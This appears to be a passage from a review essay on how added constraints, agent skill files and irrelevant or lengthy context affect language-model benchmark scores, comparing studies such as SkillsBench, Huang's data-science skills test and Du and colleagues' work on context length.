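Qi and colleagues set the temperature to zero, so running the model again on the same prompt would repeat most answers and reveal little of this chance variation. But any change in wording can make an uncertain answer right or wrong. Their most useful control is therefore a paraphrase of each mathematics problem that is as long as the version with constraints but adds no requirement.

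| Model | Still solved after paraphrase | Still solved with five constraints | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 92.7% | 86.5% | −6.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 92.6% | 87.2% | −5.4 |
| OpenReasoning-Nemotron-14B | 95.7% | 91.1% | −4.6 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 93.2% | 90.3% | −2.9 |
| GLM-Z1-32B | 97.9% | 89.9% | −8.0 |
| Qwen3-32B | 95.5% | 91.3% | −4.2 |

On average, the six models failed 5.4% of the problems they had previously solved after the paraphrase and 10.6% with the constraints. The loss from paraphrasing is thus about half as large as the loss from constraints, although Qi and colleagues call it negligible. The last column better estimates the effect of the constraints themselves. All six models did worse with constraints than with the paraphrase, so the constraints do seem to lower mathematics scores, by roughly 3 to 8 points. The effect could be slightly larger if some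 paraphrases made the problems harder.

The paraphrase control covers only mathematics, where most models lost the least. For code, the formula above helps show how much of the loss luck could explain. Luck lowers the score most when a model has the same chance of success on every task, because solving a task once then doesn't predict solving it again. Even then, the expected SustainScore equals the model's original accuracy. GPT-4.1 mini originally solved 77.1% of the programming tasks but solved only 50.8% of those again, so luck can't account for the whole loss. GLM-Z1-32B's score of 38.2% is less conclusive because its original accuracy was only 43.3%. This argument doesn't help with multi-hop questions, where even Claude Sonnet 4.5 had an original accuracy of 45.1%.

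Qi and colleagues tried putting the constraints first, telling the model to prioritize a correct solution over the constraints, and telling it to think before writing an answer that met them. The results varied by model, and none of these changes restored the lost accuracy for every model. GLM-Z1-32B fell from 89.9% to 77.9% when told to think first.

### Keeping the score by ignoring the instruction

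SustainScore doesn't count whether the model obeyed the constraints on the second run, so a model could score well by ignoring them. This complicates the paper's suggestion that reinforcement learning (training that rewards good results) makes models more robust to constraints. Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B, which was trained this way on mathematics, kept 95.8% of its solved problems, while Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, which shares its base model, kept 92.8%. But on IFEval, a standard test of instruction following, Open-Reasoner-Zero scored only 52.8%, compared with 87.4% for Qwen. It may have maintained its mathematics score by following fewer instructions.

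Two other comparisons fit the paper's suggestion better. AceReason-Nemotron-14B and a Llama 3.1 8B model trained by reinforcement learning followed instructions almost as well as their ordinary counterparts, and still solved a larger share of the problems they had solved without the added instruction. Their advantages of 1.8 and 0.8 points are too small to settle whether the suggestion is right.

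### Many instructions at once

Five constraints are few compared with the number in a long system prompt. IFScale, a 2025 benchmark by Jaroslawicz and colleagues, uses up to 500. The model must write a business report that includes a list of given words, and its score is the share of those words that appear. Kutomanov's 2026 review of this research, *Instruction Capacity*, reports that even the best of 20 models included only 68% of the words when given 500. Some models, such as o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, stayed almost flawless up to a certain number and then declined quickly. Others, such as GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4, declined steadily. Because a business report has no single correct answer, IFScale measures how many instructions a model follows, but not whether they make it worse at solving a problem.

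Kutomanov also measured how many simple rules GPT-4o mini could handle. Each rule told the model to replace one word with another in a meaningless text, so a program could check every replacement. The model could handle 37 or 38 rules while making 95% of the replacements correctly. The limit fell to 18 or 19 when words to replace were packed as densely as possible into the text.

Long lists of instructions go wrong partly because success rates multiply. If a model follows each of ten instructions 95% of the time, independently of the others, it will follow all ten in only 0.95¹⁰, or 60%, of its responses. Harada, Yamazaki and colleagues (2025), in *When Instructions Multiply*, tested whether this was the whole explanation. They gave models writing tasks with up to ten instructions that didn't conflict, and tried to predict how often a response would follow them all. For ten instructions,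 multiplying the success rates measured when each appeared alone gave an average error of 34 points. Multiplying the rates measured when all ten appeared together reduced the error to 2 points. So a model is less likely to follow an individual instruction when others accompany it. In the programming part of the study, Claude 3.5 Sonnet kept to a limit on line length 97% of the time when it was the only style rule, and 2% when there were five others.

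Harada and colleagues added between one and six style rules to 500 basic Python problems, such as including a license notice or keeping variable names within a certain length. As the number of rules grew, the share of programs that passed their tests stayed fairly stable, but the share that also obeyed every rule fell sharply.

The two studies measure different things, so this result need not contradict the large losses on code in SustainScore. Harada's style rules mostly don't affect a program's logic, while Qi's constraints can specify its method or the words in its names. Harada's comparison also starts with one rule in place, so it doesn't measure any harm from the first rule. Finally, gains can offset losses in an average over all problems, but SustainScore counts only losses.

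Qi and colleagues also tested how the number of constraints affects mathematics, by requiring responses to include between 1 and 16 keywords. Across eight models, responses met more than 94% of the keyword constraints on average, but the models solved only 84% of the problems they had solved before. Most of the decline came with the first five keywords. Some of the 16% loss is presumably the same chance variation seen with the paraphrase.

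### Many instructions or conflicting ones?

Longer lists of instructions are also more likely to contain conflicts. Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava tried to separate the effect of length from the effect of conflicts by varying the two independently (*Position, Role or Label?*, 2026). They gave 14 open-weight models an operator message with 2, 4, 8 or 12 instructions. Some instructions conflicted, for example by each naming a different tool to call first. Filler lines kept the list the same length when the number of conflicts changed. The score was the share of conflicts in which the model acted on one of the competing instructions.

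| Change | Qwen 3 | Qwen 3.5 | gpt-oss |
|---|---|---|---|
| From one conflict to three, among eight instructions | −4.0 points | −1.0 | −8.8 |
| From two instructions to twelve, with one conflict | +9.6 points | −17.6 | +1.4 |

Only the 17.6-point fall is clearly different from zero, and it may be specific to one prompt layout. With six conflicts instead of one in the same twelve lines, the Qwen 3.5 score rose by 11.8 points. The experiment used just ten sets of instructions, so it could easily have missed a moderate effect. It also measures whether a model acts on an instruction at all, not whether it gets a task right. It is not good evidence that either the number of instructions or conflict between them lowers benchmark scores, but it doesn't rule out either effect.

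### The fall from 93% to 27%

*Did You Forget What I Asked?* (Mittal, 2026) reports a much larger effect. According to its abstract, formatting constraints can reduce task accuracy, and one model's GSM8K score fell from 93% to 27%. The model was OpenAI's o4-mini, and the format rules, such as writing only in capitals or using no commas, came from IFEval. Kutomanov's review repeats the GSM8K figure.

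But the two percentages come from different tasks. The 93% is for one problem with no format rule, and the 27% is for three problems in a single prompt with a format rule.

| Model | One problem, no rule | One problem, one rule | Three problems, one rule | Five problems, one rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 93.3% | 85.9% | 26.7% | 53.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 87.8% | 84.4% | 76.7% | 77.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 94.4% | 83.3% | 64.4% | 61.1% |

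The fair comparison is between the first two columns, where o4-mini lost 7.4 points, DeepSeek 3.4 and Llama 11.1. Mittal gives no score for three problems without a format rule, so these results don't show how much of the remaining fall comes from the rule and how much from the extra problems.

Mittal suggests that o4-mini used its reasoning on the format, leaving less for the mathematics. That could explain a low score, but not why the model did twice as well with five problems as with three. The results may be partly due to the grading method, which takes the last number in the response as the answer. This works poorly when a response contains three answers, and a format rule can also put another number last, for example in a postscript.

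Results on other tasks give more reason to suspect the grading. Adding a format rule barely changed scores on TriviaQA, a set of factual questions, where the grader accepts the right answer anywhere in the response. It lowered scores on MMLU by 6 to 10 points. MMLU's grader looks for a phrase such as "The answer is (B)" and, failing that, takes the first capital letter from A to D. If a response were written in capitals, this second rule, applied literally, would grade "THE CORRECT ANSWER IS B" as C, because of the C in "CORRECT". MMLU questions may also be harder to combine with a format rule than trivia, so grading probably doesn't explain the whole drop.

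### Three failures that one score can confuse

When an added instruction lowers the score, the model may have got the task wrong, or it may have given the right solution in a form the grader couldn't use. A model can also solve the task but break the instruction, which an ordinary accuracy score won't show. These examples, from Qi and colleagues and from Mittal, show how each case would score on two simple checks.

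| What happened | Example | Check on the answer | Check on the instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong solution | Claude Sonnet 4.5 adds 40, 36 and 46 crabs and gets 86 | Fail | Pass |
| Right solution, broken instruction | DeepSeek-V3.1 correctly finds that two baseball teams have 33 players, but uses commas after being told not to | Pass | Fail |
| Right solution, unusable form | Gemini 2.5 Flash writes correct code under the wrong function name | Fail | Pass |

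The first and last rows get the same marks, so even checking both the answer and the instruction doesn't distinguish them. In Gemini's case, the task was to write a function called "are_intervals_intersecting", and one constraint required the word "close" in the function or variable names. Gemini named the function "are_close_intervals_intersecting". The logic was correct, but tests that call the original name would fail.

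The failure was partly Gemini's fault, not just the grader's. A larger program that called the function by its original name would also have failed, and Gemini could have met the constraint by putting "close" in a variable name. But the mistake was in combining two instructions about names, so it isn't evidence about whether Gemini can compare intervals. It also shows that a constraint can cause an error even when an earlier answer satisfied it.

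Qi and colleagues read 50 failed responses and found both wrong reasoning and answers in the wrong form. They then used a language model to sort the mathematics failures. Models that answered directly made more reasoning errors, while models that wrote long chains of reasoning more often reached the right solution but presented it incorrectly. Two models with the same SustainScore could therefore need different fixes. When models failed, they also gave more attention (a measure of how strongly a model draws on each part of its prompt) to the constraints.

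Graders can also limit scores before anyone adds an instruction. Five of the six flagship models in the SustainScore study had the same original accuracy on code, 77.1%. A shared problem with the tests or the harness seems more likely than five equally good models.

Instruction-following needs to be checked separately from task accuracy. Mittal found 187 cases in which a model got an added task right but broke a format rule it had followed without the task. Models were especially likely to break rules about how a response ends. In one case, o4-mini had to write a rap that finished with "Peace!" and summarize a news article. It ended the rap correctly, then put the summary after it. Models mostly still obeyed bans on commas or particular words, perhaps because these rules apply throughout the response.

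In Mittal's tests with a single format rule, stating the rule more prominently and adding a reminder at the end of the prompt raised compliance to 90–100%. The losses on GSM8K and MMLU were measured with these same prompts, so better compliance did not prevent them.

Where possible, a program should check whether responses follow instructions. When Harada and colleagues used GPT-4o to judge responses to prompts with ten instructions, it marked 65.7% as following all ten. According to scripts that tested each instruction, the correct figure was 21.3%.

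## Relevant, mixed and irrelevant instruction files compared

Most of the instructions in the previous section were a sentence or two long, and researchers chose them because they should not change the answer. Developers usually add instructions they expect to help, and for agents they often put them in skill files. In 2026, several groups measured whether skill files raise scores, and two also tested files about an unrelated subject.

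### How an agent finds and loads a skill file

A skill is a folder with a text file called SKILL.md and sometimes scripts, templates or reference documents. SKILL.md gives a name, a one-line description and then the instructions. The agent uses the names and descriptions to decide which skills in its library look useful. When it opens a skill, the full text of SKILL.md enters its prompt, and it can then read the other documents or run the scripts.

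Skills can therefore fail to help because the library has no suitable one, or because the agent never opens it or misapplies it. An irrelevant skill that stays closed adds little more than its name and description to the prompt, so it is a much weaker test of distraction than an irrelevant document pasted before the question.

*SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) counted about 2 million listings of public skills. The typical SKILL.md was about 1,200 tokens long.

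### Scores under each condition

Li and colleagues gave agents 87 professional tasks, such as finding floods in river data, with and without relevant skills. Liu, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *How Well Do Agentic Skills Work in the Wild*, used 84 tasks from the same benchmark, but in some conditions the agents had to search a library of about 34,000 skills. Han, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Skills-Bench*, tested 98 public software-engineering skills, each on ten tasks derived from that skill.

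Three other studies put the skill text directly into the model's prompt. *Do LLM-Generated Skills Make Better AI Data Scientists?* (Huang, 2026) compared data-science instructions with equally long instructions about office supplies. *SkillCenter* (Sha, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compared skills found by keyword search with irrelevant skills and with the one skill the task needed. *From Context to Skills* (Si, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested skills that restate the rules in a long document the model was also given.

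| Study and models | No file | Relevant | Mixed or chosen automatically | Irrelevant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues, average of 18 setups | 33.9% | 50.5% | | |
| Liu and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.6 | 35.4% | 51.2% | 40.1% | |
| Liu and colleagues, Kimi K2.5 | 21.8% | 38.9% | 33.5% | |
| Han and colleagues, average of 4 setups | 76.6% | | 76.9% | |
| Si and colleagues, GPT-4.1 | 11.1% | 16.5% | | |
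| Huang, average of 9 setups | 68.3% | 67.5% | | 66.9% |
| Sha and colleagues, Claude Haiku 4.5, familiar tasks | 87% | | 83% | 84% |
| Sha and colleagues, Claude Haiku 4.5, research details | 0% | 72% | 0% | 0% |

Scores are comparable only within a row, because the tasks, models and grading differ between studies. Assigning the instruction files to columns also took some judgment. Han and colleagues' skills count as mixed because each is a broad reference work and a task needs only part of it. Huang's skills count as relevant because they cover the right kind of work, although some of their advice was wrong for the task.

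### Where a relevant file helps most

Scores rise most on tasks that need information the model doesn't have. Sha and colleagues invented 260 small tasks, each with an arbitrary rule, such as a custom checksum, explained only in a matching skill. All four models scored 0% with no skill, with skills from a keyword search, and with irrelevant skills of matched length. With the matching skill, Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 72% and the other three scored at least 98%.

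The same thing happened on 18 tasks about details from real research papers, such as reagent doses and cohort sizes. The models scored between 61% and 78% with the right skill and 0% in every other condition.

The zeros were almost guaranteed, since nobody can guess an arbitrary checksum. But the experiment shows that models will read and apply a skill when they need it. They still failed 22% to 39% of the research tasks when they had the right document. Each task asked for a few exact values, so a single mistake may have been enough to fail it.

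SkillsBench has more realistic examples. In one task, the agent must identify flood-prone stations from US river data. Without a skill, agents tried simple cut-offs or fitted the wrong distribution, and succeeded in 1 of 54 runs. The skill gives the method that US government hydrologists use, fitting a Log-Pearson Type III distribution to past floods, and the code for it. With the skill, agents succeeded in 37 of 54.

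Gains also varied by field. Skills added 28.8 points in natural science, 11.6 in software engineering, and 9.7 in mathematics and operations research. Li and colleagues suggest that models' training covers the procedures of some fields better than others. Agents without skills already scored higher in natural science (42.0%) than in software engineering (37.6%), so room for improvement can't explain why natural science gained more.

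The average gain of 16.6 points in SkillsBench (16.2 in an earlier version that later papers still cite) is best read as the effect of good skills on tasks that call for them. Contributors had to submit tasks that were significantly easier with skills, and reviewers rejected tasks on which skills made no measurable difference. The skills also came from the top quarter for quality, averaging 10.1 out of 12 on the researchers' own scale, compared with 6.2 for public skills in general.

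Liu and colleagues make the stronger objection that some SkillsBench skills amount to a solution guide. In a flood-detection task, one skill explains how to download the water levels, another gives the address of the flood thresholds, and a third contains code for counting the flood days. Li and colleagues screened skills for leaked answers, including file names and expected outputs from the task. Both descriptions can be accurate, because a set of skills can omit the answer and still cover every step towards it.

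SkillsBench has no control with irrelevant skills, so some of the gain could come from the longer prompt. That seems unlikely to matter much, because irrelevant skills of matched length produced no real gain for any model in Sha and colleagues' experiments.

### Knowing how and doing it reliably

A skill can also help when the model already has the knowledge but doesn't reliably use it. The most useful skill in Han and colleagues' benchmark raised the score by 17.7 points. It explains how to manage a program's settings with Viper, a standard library. Agents used Viper in all 40 runs with the skill, but in only 20 of 40 without it. In the other 20, they often wrote their own settings loader, which passed the tests they wrote for it but failed the benchmark's.

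In *Demystifying Agent Skills*, Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2026) think that skills usually work by keeping the agent to a reliable sequence of steps. They labelled a sample of agent runs by what the added material did. In the runs with a skill, it served as this kind of "procedural anchor" 65.7% of the time and supplied missing knowledge only 4.5% of the time.

This seems to contradict Sha and colleagues, who found skills decisive only where the model lacked knowledge, but the two studies used very different tasks. Sha's tasks were research questions with one-line answers that a model either knows or doesn't, while Jiang's agents worked through long computer tasks and solved about half of them without help. The labels are also weaker evidence than pass rates, because they are judgments about why a run went well or badly.

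Si and colleagues tested skills that restated information already in the prompt. They used CL-bench, a set of 1,899 tasks in which the model must learn unfamiliar rules or procedures from a document that averages about 10,000 tokens. Adding a skill that set out the document's rules raised GPT-4.1's score from 11.1% to 16.5%. GPT-5.1 gained 4.7 points on a baseline of 21.1%, and GPT-5.2 gained 3.2 points on a baseline of 18.2%.

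The gains depended heavily on how the skill was made. They were only about 1 point when a model read the document and wrote the skill in a single pass. They were larger when one copy of the model wrote test questions about the document, another tried to answer them, and further copies revised the skill after each failure. Too many revisions made the skill worse. GPT-4.1 scored 15.9% with the version from the first round and 14.7% with the version from the fifth, because later versions increasingly dealt with extreme questions. The 16.5% score came from choosing the best round for each document.

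### Where the task prompt is already enough

Huang's study is the most direct comparison of relevant and irrelevant instructions. Huang had Gemini 2.5 Pro write one skill for each of four kinds of data-science work: cleaning data, writing database queries, running statistical tests and producing reports. The irrelevant skill, about office supplies, had the same layout as these and was within 1% of their length. Nine model setups from 2024 or 2025, ranging from GPT-4o mini to Claude Sonnet 4, attempted 56 tasks.

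| Kind of work | No skill | Data-science skill | Office-supply skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports | 97.6% | 99.2% | 97.6% |
| Database queries | 88.9% | 91.3% | 89.7% |
| Data cleaning | 57.1% | 50.8% | 52.4% |
| Statistical tests | 29.4% | 28.6% | 27.8% |
| All | 68.3% | 67.5% | 66.9% |

None of the overall differences is statistically significant. The models had little room to improve on reports and queries. They had much more on tasks involving statistical tests, but the skill made no difference there either. Huang attributes this to the models' trouble doing the calculations without running code. Written advice doesn't solve that problem. A relevant file may therefore not help a model that already knows what to do, or one that can't do it even when told.

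The skills made the average prompt about 4.5 times as long, from 287 tokens to 1,293, and users pay for the extra tokens whether or not the answers improve.

Sha and colleagues found much the same on a larger set of programming and data-processing tasks. Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 96% with no skills, with three skills from a keyword search, and with three irrelevant skills. Claude Sonnet 4.6 stayed within one percentage point of 93%. GPT-5 mini fell from 93% to 91% with either kind of skill. Claude Haiku 4.5 fell the most, from 87% to 83% with the keyword-search skills and to 84% with the irrelevant ones.

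This experiment was unlikely to show much benefit from skills. The researchers left out any field in which a model had solved nothing. For both Gemini and Haiku, this removed the 49 tasks with the most room for improvement. The keyword search also looked only at titles. In the test on research papers, it returned items such as a TensorFlow recipe instead of the right protocol, even though the library contained it. Many of the skills found by search were probably irrelevant too, which would explain why they did no better than the placebo.

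Software engineering leaves more room to improve, and in Han and colleagues' study the prompt loaded the skill, so the agents did not have to find it. Even so, the average share of checks passed rose only from 76.6% without the skill to 76.9% with it. Scores were identical with and without the skill in 69% of the paired runs, and only about half of those ties were perfect scores.

The same instruction file can help one agent and be redundant for another. A skill about Vitest, a tool for testing JavaScript programs, raised GPT-5.4 mini's score by 41 points in OpenAI's Codex harness. Vitest was missing at the start of each task, and this agent installed it in four of ten runs without the skill and in all ten with it. The other three setups installed it in nine or ten runs even without the skill, and the skill had no consistent effect on them.

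The benefit of skills varies with the harness even when the model stays the same. For 40 of the 98 skills, Kimi K2.6 scored higher with the skill in one harness and lower in the other. Many of these reversals are probably due to chance, because each task ran only once. SkillsBench provides firmer evidence because it ran every task three times. Skills added 18.2 points for Claude Opus 4.7 in Claude Code but 11.1 in OpenHands, an open-source harness.

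### When part of a relevant file gets in the way

An instruction file can cover the right subject and still contain a detail that is wrong for the task. In one of Han and colleagues' tasks, the agent had to write four files that automate software tests and put them in a folder called "ci". The skill included a template for almost the same kind of file, but the template's first line gave a different folder. Claude Haiku 4.5 passed all 16 checks without the skill. When it had the skill, it used the template's folder, and 14 checks failed because the files were not in "ci".

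As with the misnamed function in Qi and colleagues' study, the tests couldn't use the work in the form the agent delivered, though the files themselves may have been fine. This problem seems to be common. In 118 pairs of runs, the skill lowered the score by at least 50 points. In 39 of those pairs, the agent with the skill left out the required file or put it in the wrong place, which the agent without the skill never did.

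Huang describes a similar conflict in data cleaning. The task was to fill in missing ages with the median and missing ports with "Unknown". The skill's reference notes recommended copying the previous value for numbers and writing "UNKNOWN" for text. With the notes in the prompt, the model followed them and failed the task.

But conflicts like this probably don't explain most of the loss in data cleaning. Across the 126 data-cleaning results (14 tasks in nine setups), the data-science skill lowered the number of passes by eight, and the office-supply skill, which contains no advice about missing ages, lowered it by six.

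Huang also added a sentence telling the models that the task overrides the skill. With this sentence, the models passed 12 of the 23 cases that the skill had made them fail. But they also failed eight cases that they had passed both with and without the skill, and four that the skill had helped them pass. The overall score was 68.7%, not reliably different from the score with the skill alone or with nothing added.

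Li and colleagues also found that skills lowered the score on 13 of their 87 tasks. They give three reasons, including that some skills prescribe a heavy procedure where a simple one would do. These reasons are plausible, but the drops are small. Each task had 54 runs per condition, so the largest drop, 7.4 points, is a difference of four runs, and some of the examples rest on a single run. If skills had no effect on some tasks, chance would still produce drops like these.

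Their evidence that short skills work better is also weaker than it looks. Skills of compact or standard length added about 20 points and the longest ones added 0.7, but only five tasks had skills that long. Tasks with four or more skills gained 10.1 points, compared with about 18 or 19 for tasks with fewer. Each task came with its own skills, so the tasks with long or numerous skills may have been harder to help with. Huang's study avoids this problem by deleting sections from the same skill. Removing the examples, the reference notes or both made almost no difference, with scores between 67.3% and 68.5%. But those skills weren't helping even when complete, so the experiment could hardly have shown which parts of a useful skill to keep.

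### Choosing from a library

In SkillsBench, every task comes with a few suitable skills. Liu and colleagues made the agent's choice progressively harder. These are the results for the easiest and hardest conditions, each based on three runs of 84 tasks.

| Skills available | Claude Opus 4.6 | Kimi K2.5 | Qwen3.5-397B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suitable ones, with an order to load them all | 55.4% | 38.5% | 41.2% |
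| Suitable ones, and the agent decides what to load | 51.2% | 38.9% | 31.6% |
| Five that the agent finds in a library with none written for the task | 38.4% | 19.8% | 19.7% |
| None | 35.4% | 21.8% | 20.5% |

When Claude chose which skills to load, it loaded all the suitable ones in only 49% of runs. With related skills added as distractors, that share fell to 31% and the score fell from 51.2% to 43.5%. The suitable skills were still available, so at least part of the drop in score came from Claude not loading them. An evaluator could not tell from the score alone whether Claude had failed to load those skills or had been confused by the distractors while working. Qwen, by contrast, scored 33.7% with the distractors, slightly more than without them.

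When Claude had to search the full library, which included the suitable skills, it scored 40.1%. In a separate test of the search tools, the best method put about two-thirds of the suitable skills among its top five results.

The last step shows that nearly all the benefit disappeared once no suitable skill was available. Kimi scored 2.0 points lower with the skills it found than with none, and Qwen scored 0.8 points lower. These differences are only five and two runs out of 252, too few to support Liu and colleagues' conclusion that irrelevant skills can actively mislead an agent and that weaker models are more likely to be hurt. Claude gained 3.0 points, but that is only about eight runs, so it is not clear that Claude differed from the others.

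It is also an imperfect test of irrelevant context. The agents chose the five skills because they looked useful, and some probably were, at least in part. Claude opened a skill in only 16% of these runs, so most of the skill text never reached its prompt.

Adapting the skills to the task may recover some of the benefit. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks that comes with no skills of its own, Claude Opus 4.6's score rose from 57.7% to 65.5% when it could search the library and rewrite the skills it found. The rewriting method includes exploring the task first, so some of the gain may come from that extra work.

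Jiang and colleagues varied the size of the skill library instead. They mixed each task's intended skill with other real skills, some chosen to be easily confused with it. As the library grew from 5 skills to 100, intended skills fell from 29.6% to 3.3% of the skills agents used, but success on the tasks stayed about the same.

If each pool contained one intended skill, picking at random would have found it 20% and 1% of the time, so the agents did little better than chance in the small pools. Jiang and colleagues point out that a related skill can still offer useful guidance. Alternatively, the agents may have solved most of these tasks without needing any skill, in which case picking the wrong one would have little effect on their scores.

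### Skills without a human expert

In SkillsBench, Li and colleagues asked agents to write skills for a task, then had a fresh session attempt the task with them. Huang reports that model-written skills gave no overall benefit in an earlier version of the benchmark. In the current version, they lower scores by 8.1 points for Claude Opus 4.7, 11.3 for GPT-5.5 and 11.5 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, compared with using no skills.

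The researchers examined 12 recorded runs by GPT-5.5 and Gemini, and in 10 of them the agent never opened the skills, so their advice can't have misled it. The runs therefore don't support the conclusion that models write harmful advice, and the loss for these two models remains largely unexplained. Claude had to write the skill and solve the task in the same session, and on one task the writing used up the session before Claude had produced an answer.

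The clearest example of bad advice is a skill for calculating the mass of a scanned object. It specified that the measurements were in millimeters, and the answer was wrong by a factor of a thousand. The benchmark's maintainers later changed the test to accept the millimeter reading as well, so it is less certain that the advice was bad.

Other studies had more success with skills that no expert wrote. Si and colleagues' skills, generated entirely by models, raised scores by 3 to 5 points. Jiang and colleagues made skills from records of agents' earlier runs and compared them with cleaned-up versions of those records. These are their results on Terminal-Bench 2.

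| Added text | GPT-5.3-Codex | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| None | 59.4% | 50.0% |
| Records of five successful runs | 44.5% | 62.3% |
| Skill made from the same five runs | 75.5% | 79.2% |
| Skill made from five failed runs | 51.6% | 47.7% |

The records and the skill in the middle rows come from the same experience, but the records also include dead ends and irrelevant detail. GPT-5.3-Codex lost 15 points with the records and gained 16 with the skill. But on another benchmark, Terminal-Bench-Pro, the same model improved by about 20 points with either form.

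The earlier runs appear to come from the same tasks that the agents then attempted, which would make these skills closer to notes from a previous attempt than to general advice. Such notes are still useful for anyone who repeats similar work. This may also explain why the self-written skills in SkillsBench and Huang's study did not help. The models that wrote them had no successful attempt to learn from, so they could mostly write down what a similar model would already know.

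### What "no significant difference" leaves open

Several of these studies found little or no effect, but they differ in how large an effect they could have missed. In Huang's study, the 95% confidence interval runs from a loss of 3.8 points to a gain of 2.0 for the data-science skills, and from a loss of 3.4 to a gain of 0.6 for the office-supply skill. These intervals rule out a large average effect, but irrelevant instructions could still have lowered these models' scores by 3 points.

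The uncertainty is greater for the tasks that matter most, the 17 of 56 that were of middling difficulty, with success rates between 30% and 80%. On those, the interval for the data-science skill runs from −11.1 to +5.2 points. Huang also did not test a skill written by a human expert, so it is hard to know whether the benchmark would have detected a good skill at all.

The larger sample in Sha and colleagues' study suggests that a small loss can be real. With irrelevant skills, Claude Haiku 4.5 solved a net 57 fewer of 1,979 tasks, a drop of 2.9 points that is unlikely to be chance in a sample that large. GPT-5 mini's net loss of 7 out of 499 could easily be chance. Both results fit within Huang's interval. Together, the two studies suggest that irrelevant instructions of this length lower these models' scores by 0 to about 3 points on tasks they can mostly already do.

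Han and colleagues' average is the most precise of these results. With 3,920 pairs of runs, chance would usually move it by less than a point. So the skills made almost no difference on average for the models tested (GPT-5.4 mini, Kimi K2.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5).

Their verdicts on individual skills are much less certain. They class 92 of the 98 skills as "Ineffective", but each verdict is based on ten tasks, and they acknowledge that the label means only that they detected no effect. The other six verdicts also need caution, because at the 5% threshold they used, up to about five of 98 useless skills would appear to help or harm by chance. The two largest effects, a gain of 17.7 points from the Viper skill and a loss of 17.0 from one about asynchronous programming in Python, are harder to dismiss because each was in the same direction in all four setups.

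## Whether length or content lowers the score

Irrelevant text makes a prompt longer, so when it lowers a score, either its content or the extra length could be the cause. The skill-file experiments controlled for length by making the irrelevant file as long as the relevant one. This shows whether a file's advice helps, but not whether length alone lowers the score. Since 2025, several groups have tried to measure the effect of length directly, and they disagree about its size.

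### What else changes when a prompt grows

Adding context to a prompt can change several things at once, any of which could lower the score. Suppose a prompt gives the facts about Mara's pens, then 30,000 tokens of a shop's sales records, then the question. The records make the prompt longer, mention other people's pens, and put the facts far from the question. If the question were about every sale in the records, the model would also have more work to do.

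Shortening a prompt can be just as misleading, because the cut may also remove relevant content. In *Distractor-Aware Truncation*, Arjmandi (2026) used BABILong, a test that hides simple facts about people's whereabouts in the text of old books. Cutting the middle 75% out of each prompt lowered GPT-5.5's score from 92.1% to 30.8%, but it also removed at least one of the hidden facts from 99.2% of the prompts. When Arjmandi aimed for the same reduction but removed only irrelevant text, the score went from 93.3% to 95.0%.

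Researchers have used five main designs to separate length from everything else.

| Design | What it tries to rule out | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Blank filler, such as thousands of spaces | Distracting content | Whether so many blanks confuse the model |
| Masked filler, which the model can't attend to | Any influence from the filler's content | Whether the gap it leaves confuses the model |
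| Neutral prose, such as one sentence repeated | Facts that resemble the evidence | Whether the prose still distracts a little |
| Related passages swapped for less related ones of equal length | Length | Whether the replacements also distract |
| Evidence moved next to the question | Distance | Whether the filler itself does harm |

### The case for length

Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) argued in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* that length alone is enough to lower a model's score. They split each test item into evidence and a question, and put up to 30,000 tokens of filler between them. They used GSM8K, MMLU, the programming test HumanEval, and VarSum, a simple task of their own that lists the values of 50 variables and asks for the sum of three.

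These are the results for Llama 3.1 8B with 30,000 tokens of filler. The last four columns show the change in percentage points.

| Task | Score without filler | Essays | Spaces | Masked filler | Spaces, with evidence next to the question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VarSum | 96–97% | −85.0 | −48.0 | −50.0 | −20.0 |
| GSM8K | 86–88% | −12.3 | −7.0 | −19.6 | −7.1 |
| MMLU | 63% | −24.2 | −20.2 | −21.1 | −19.4 |
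| HumanEval | 57% | −47.6 | −31.7 | −50.0 | −18.3 |

The other small model, Mistral 7B, lost between 20 and 66 points with essays and between 8 and 34 with masked filler. Du and colleagues ran each experiment only once, and some of the results are erratic. For example, Llama lost 70 points on VarSum with 26,250 masked tokens but 50 with 30,000.

The argument that length alone lowers scores has five premises:

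1. Scores fall when irrelevant text makes a prompt longer.
2. The model can still find the evidence.
3. The distance between the evidence and the question is not the cause.
4. The filler does not distract the model.
5. The filler does not disturb the model in some other way.

If all five premises are true, only length can explain the loss. The essays support the first premise for these two models, but not the fourth, because essays have content. Spaces and masked filler are meant to support the fourth, but do so only if the fifth is also true.

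### Can the model still find the evidence?

To test whether the models could find the evidence, Du and colleagues asked them to copy out the evidence and the question word for word. With 30,000 tokens of essays added, Llama copied 97.0% of the MMLU items perfectly, the same share as without filler, but its accuracy fell by 24.2 points. This is good support for the premise that the model can find the evidence. However, Mistral's copying score on MMLU fell by 28.9 points at the same length, so some of its wrong answers may have come from failing to find the text.

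The copying test was also separate from the problem-solving test, so a model that can copy a passage when told to might still overlook it while solving a problem. In one example, Llama found the facts but failed to use them. It correctly repeated that x1 is 100 and that x2 equals x1, then said it could not work out x3 because it did not have the value of x2.

Having the model copy the evidence, then solve the problem from that copy in a fresh prompt, recovered much of the lost score. When the original prompt included 26,250 tokens of essays, this method raised Mistral's GSM8K score from 35.5% to 66.7%, so the model could evidently find the evidence among the essays. But the fresh prompt removed both the essays' content and their length, and the improvement doesn't show which had lowered the score.

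Moving the evidence next to the question tests whether the distance between them lowers the score. This reduced the drop in Llama's score from 48 points to 20 on VarSum and from 31.7 to 18.3 on HumanEval, so distance probably explains much of the harm on those tasks. It made almost no difference on MMLU or GSM8K. Distance is therefore not the whole cause, but separating the evidence from the question exaggerates the effect of length.

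### Are masked and blank filler normal inputs?

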